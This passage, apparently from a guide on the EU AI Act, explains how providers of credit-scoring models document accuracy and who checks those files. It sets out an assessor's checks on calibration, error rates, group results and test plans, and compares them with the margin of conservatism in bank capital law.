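|---|---|---|---|
| Levels and metrics of accuracy (Article 15(3)) | Two properties and one number, which the provider chose | The size of any calibration error, and how well the model separates applicants | Default rates at each score, the Brier score beside a constant forecast's, and AUROC |
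| Tested and expected accuracy, and circumstances that affect it (Article 13(3)(b)(ii)) | An undated claim | The test data, a forecast and its conditions | The test period and sample, and the effect of doubled default rates |
| Limitations of performance (Article 13(3)(b)) | Nothing | How often decisions go wrong | Both error rates at plausible thresholds |
| Performance for persons or groups (Article 13(3)(b)(v) and Annex IV, point 3) | Nothing | Any breakdown | Results by group, with numbers of cases |
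| Help with interpretation (Article 13(3)(b)(vii)) | The useful fact that about 17 in 100 people scoring 17% default | What counts as default, over what period, and what coverage means for one person | Definitions and wording that a loan officer understands |
| Test procedures and reports (Annex IV, point 2(g)) | Nothing | Evidence for the claim | Data description, logs and signed reports |
| Suitability of the metrics (Annex IV, point 4) | Nothing | Why calibration and coverage suit a lending decision | Reasons tied to the intended purpose and the risks |
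| Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance (Article 9(8)) | A coverage target, perhaps set in advance | Pass marks for errors and calibration | A test plan older than the results |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72 and Annex IV, point 9) | Nothing | How anyone would notice that the claim had become false | A monitoring plan with triggers |

The sentence helps most with interpretation, because a lender can use calibrated probabilities to price loans or set money aside. Reporting interval width wouldn't fix the coverage claim in the second half, because the model outputs the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The provider would do better to drop that claim or state coverage separately for defaulters and repayers.

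### Who judges the file

For credit scoring, the first judge is the provider. Article 43 prescribes *internal control* for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, a procedure that involves no outside body. Life and health insurance systems follow the same route. According to the copy of the Act's text in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the provider makes three checks:

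- its quality management system complies with the Act;
- the information in the technical documentation shows that the system meets the requirements;
- the design process and the monitoring after sale match what the documentation describes.

The last of these can reveal that the developers tuned the model on test data that the file describes as untouched. However, Annex VI doesn't require the provider to have anyone other than those developers do the check. AESIA warns that a model card depends on the integrity of whoever wrote it, and internal control has the same weakness. A provider would be wise to choose a checker who did not build the model and has no stake in the launch date.

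Biometric systems, in point 1 of Annex III, are the main exception. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or *common specifications*, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, called a notified body. If there is no cited standard or common specification on accuracy in December 2027, a company selling high-risk face recognition will need an outside assessor, while a company selling credit scores will not. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses by a delegated act.

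Annex I products, such as medical devices, are assessed under their own product law, with the Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

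Under *Annex VII* in the European Commission's online edition, a notified body can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them and require further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also examine the trained model, but only after other reasonable means have failed. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. For a probability forecaster, the most useful extra test might be to recalculate calibration and error rates on cases the provider has never seen.

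After sale, national market surveillance authorities take over and can demand the documentation and, where necessary, the test data. When a financial institution uses a system to provide its services, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, so a banking supervisor may well be the first outsider to read the default model's documentation. People can also complain to the authority if they think a provider has broken the rules. Since the Digital Omnibus, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. They would probably check the age table first.

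The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on. This would include a credit model that a large AI company built on its own language model, but not a credit model that a bank provides for its own financial services.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect outsiders to find accuracy choices hard to judge, because outsiders often have limited access and resources. A declaration that gives counts as well as percentages helps, because an assessor can check much of it with a calculator.

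### An assessor's checks, in order

The Act doesn't prescribe an order for these checks, but it makes sense to start with the system's purpose and the test, because the later calculations hardly matter if the provider tested the system on the wrong people.

1. **Purpose and version.** Compare the stated purpose with the sales material. A brochure that promises fewer bad loans is a bad sign if the file only evaluates probabilities. The version in the test report must also match the version on sale, including any recalibration.
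2. **The test plan.** Check that the plan is older than the results. Suspect a threshold set after testing if the plan has no date, if a metric appears only in the results, or if the pass mark lies just beyond the outcome, such as a limit of 33% for a measured 32%.
3. **The test data.** Look for overlap with the training data. In AESIA's example of a system that detects false complaints, the provider gives each complaint an identifier calculated from its text, so that no complaint can appear in two data sets unnoticed. This catches exact copies but not two applications from the same person. Then ask who is missing from the data, such as applicants whom lenders refused.
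4. **The arithmetic.** The good borrowers refused in the three age groups number 332, 1,311 and 17, which add up to the overall 1,660. The error rates must also fit together. A default rate of 5%, a false negative rate of 32% and a 17% default rate among refused applicants imply a false positive rate of 17.5%. If the file says 10%, at least one of the figures is wrong.
5. **The margins of error.** If the provider declares a false negative rate of 32% with a margin of 0.9 points instead of about 4, it has probably divided by all 10,000 applicants rather than the 500 who defaulted.
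6. **Calibration and discrimination together.** Look for AUROC or a comparison with the constant forecast beside the calibration result. Be suspicious of a calibration result that looks too good.
7. **Coverage and width.** If the system gives intervals, ask for their width as well as their coverage. If it gives sets, ask for the coverage of each outcome and the share of cases left undecided.
8. **Error rates at real thresholds.** Find out which thresholds customers use. A provider that reports only one, and can't explain it, may have picked the most flattering.
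9. **Groups.** The group sizes should add up to the total, unless the file explains the gap. The phrase "no significant difference between groups" means little when one of them contains five defaulters.
10. **Expected accuracy and monitoring.** Ask what evidence supports the forecast, who receives the repayment data, and what result would make the provider change the declaration. Then give the instructions to a loan officer and ask what a score of 17% means.

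The specimen entry would fail the sixth check because its default rates match its scores exactly. Of the 2,000 people scored at 17%, 340 defaulted, and of the 8,000 scored at 2%, 160 did. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, chance would produce an exact match in both groups only about once in 1,300 tests. The rates match here because the example is invented, but in a real file an exact match would suggest that the provider had set the scores using the test results.

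### The margin of conservatism in bank capital law

EU law already requires one kind of probability forecast to account for estimation error. The Capital Requirements Regulation (Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 *on prudential requirements for credit institutions and amending Regulation (EU) No 648/2012*, 2013) governs how much capital banks must hold. Some banks use their own models to estimate borrowers' chances of default for this purpose. Article 179(1)(f) requires them to add a *margin of conservatism* related to the expected range of estimation errors, with a larger margin when the data or methods are poorer.

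Suppose a bank observes a default rate of 17% among 2,000 borrowers, with a 95% margin of 1.6 points. If it chose to use the top of that range, it would calculate its capital from 18.6%. With the same default rate among only 200 borrowers, it would use about 22%. Article 179(1)(f) requires the bank to hold more capital when its estimate is more uncertain, but doesn't prescribe this method or a confidence level.

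The rule shows that EU legislators can require banks to quantify measurement uncertainty, and that doing so is established practice in credit modelling. A credit model provider would therefore find it hard to argue that margins of error are too novel or difficult. But one could also argue that the AI Act does not require them, because legislators wrote an explicit allowance for estimation error when they wanted one, and the Act contains nothing similar.

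The capital rule is a poor model for an accuracy declaration because it protects the bank's solvency rather than the applicant. It is designed to push estimates upwards, which makes a conservative probability miscalibrated. For example, a lender that refuses applicants with a chance of default of 18% or more would approve all 2,000 applicants in that group using the measured 17%, but would refuse them all using the conservative 18.6%, including the 1,660 who would repay. A provider should therefore declare the estimate and its margin separately. The capital rule also doesn't concern predictive uncertainty about one borrower or require the bank to tell a borrower anything.

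A legal duty to allow for error also does not settle how large the allowance should be. *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, a staff paper from the European Banking Authority (EBA), notes that standard presentations of risk measures often treat a model's parameters as known, although banks have to estimate them. It describes the margin of conservatism as a way to cover the capital a bank might underestimate because of estimation errors, and finds that banks and supervisors still lacked a shared solution.

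In November 2025, the EBA reported that it had found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law, though banks might need some effort to combine the two. A bank that develops its own scoring model can meet most of the Act's quality management duties by following the governance rules in financial services law, but the Act makes no such allowance for the accuracy declaration. For the declaration, the bank can reuse the default data and validation reports it keeps for its supervisor, but it will probably have to add figures on wrongful refusals and results by group, which matter little for calculating capital.
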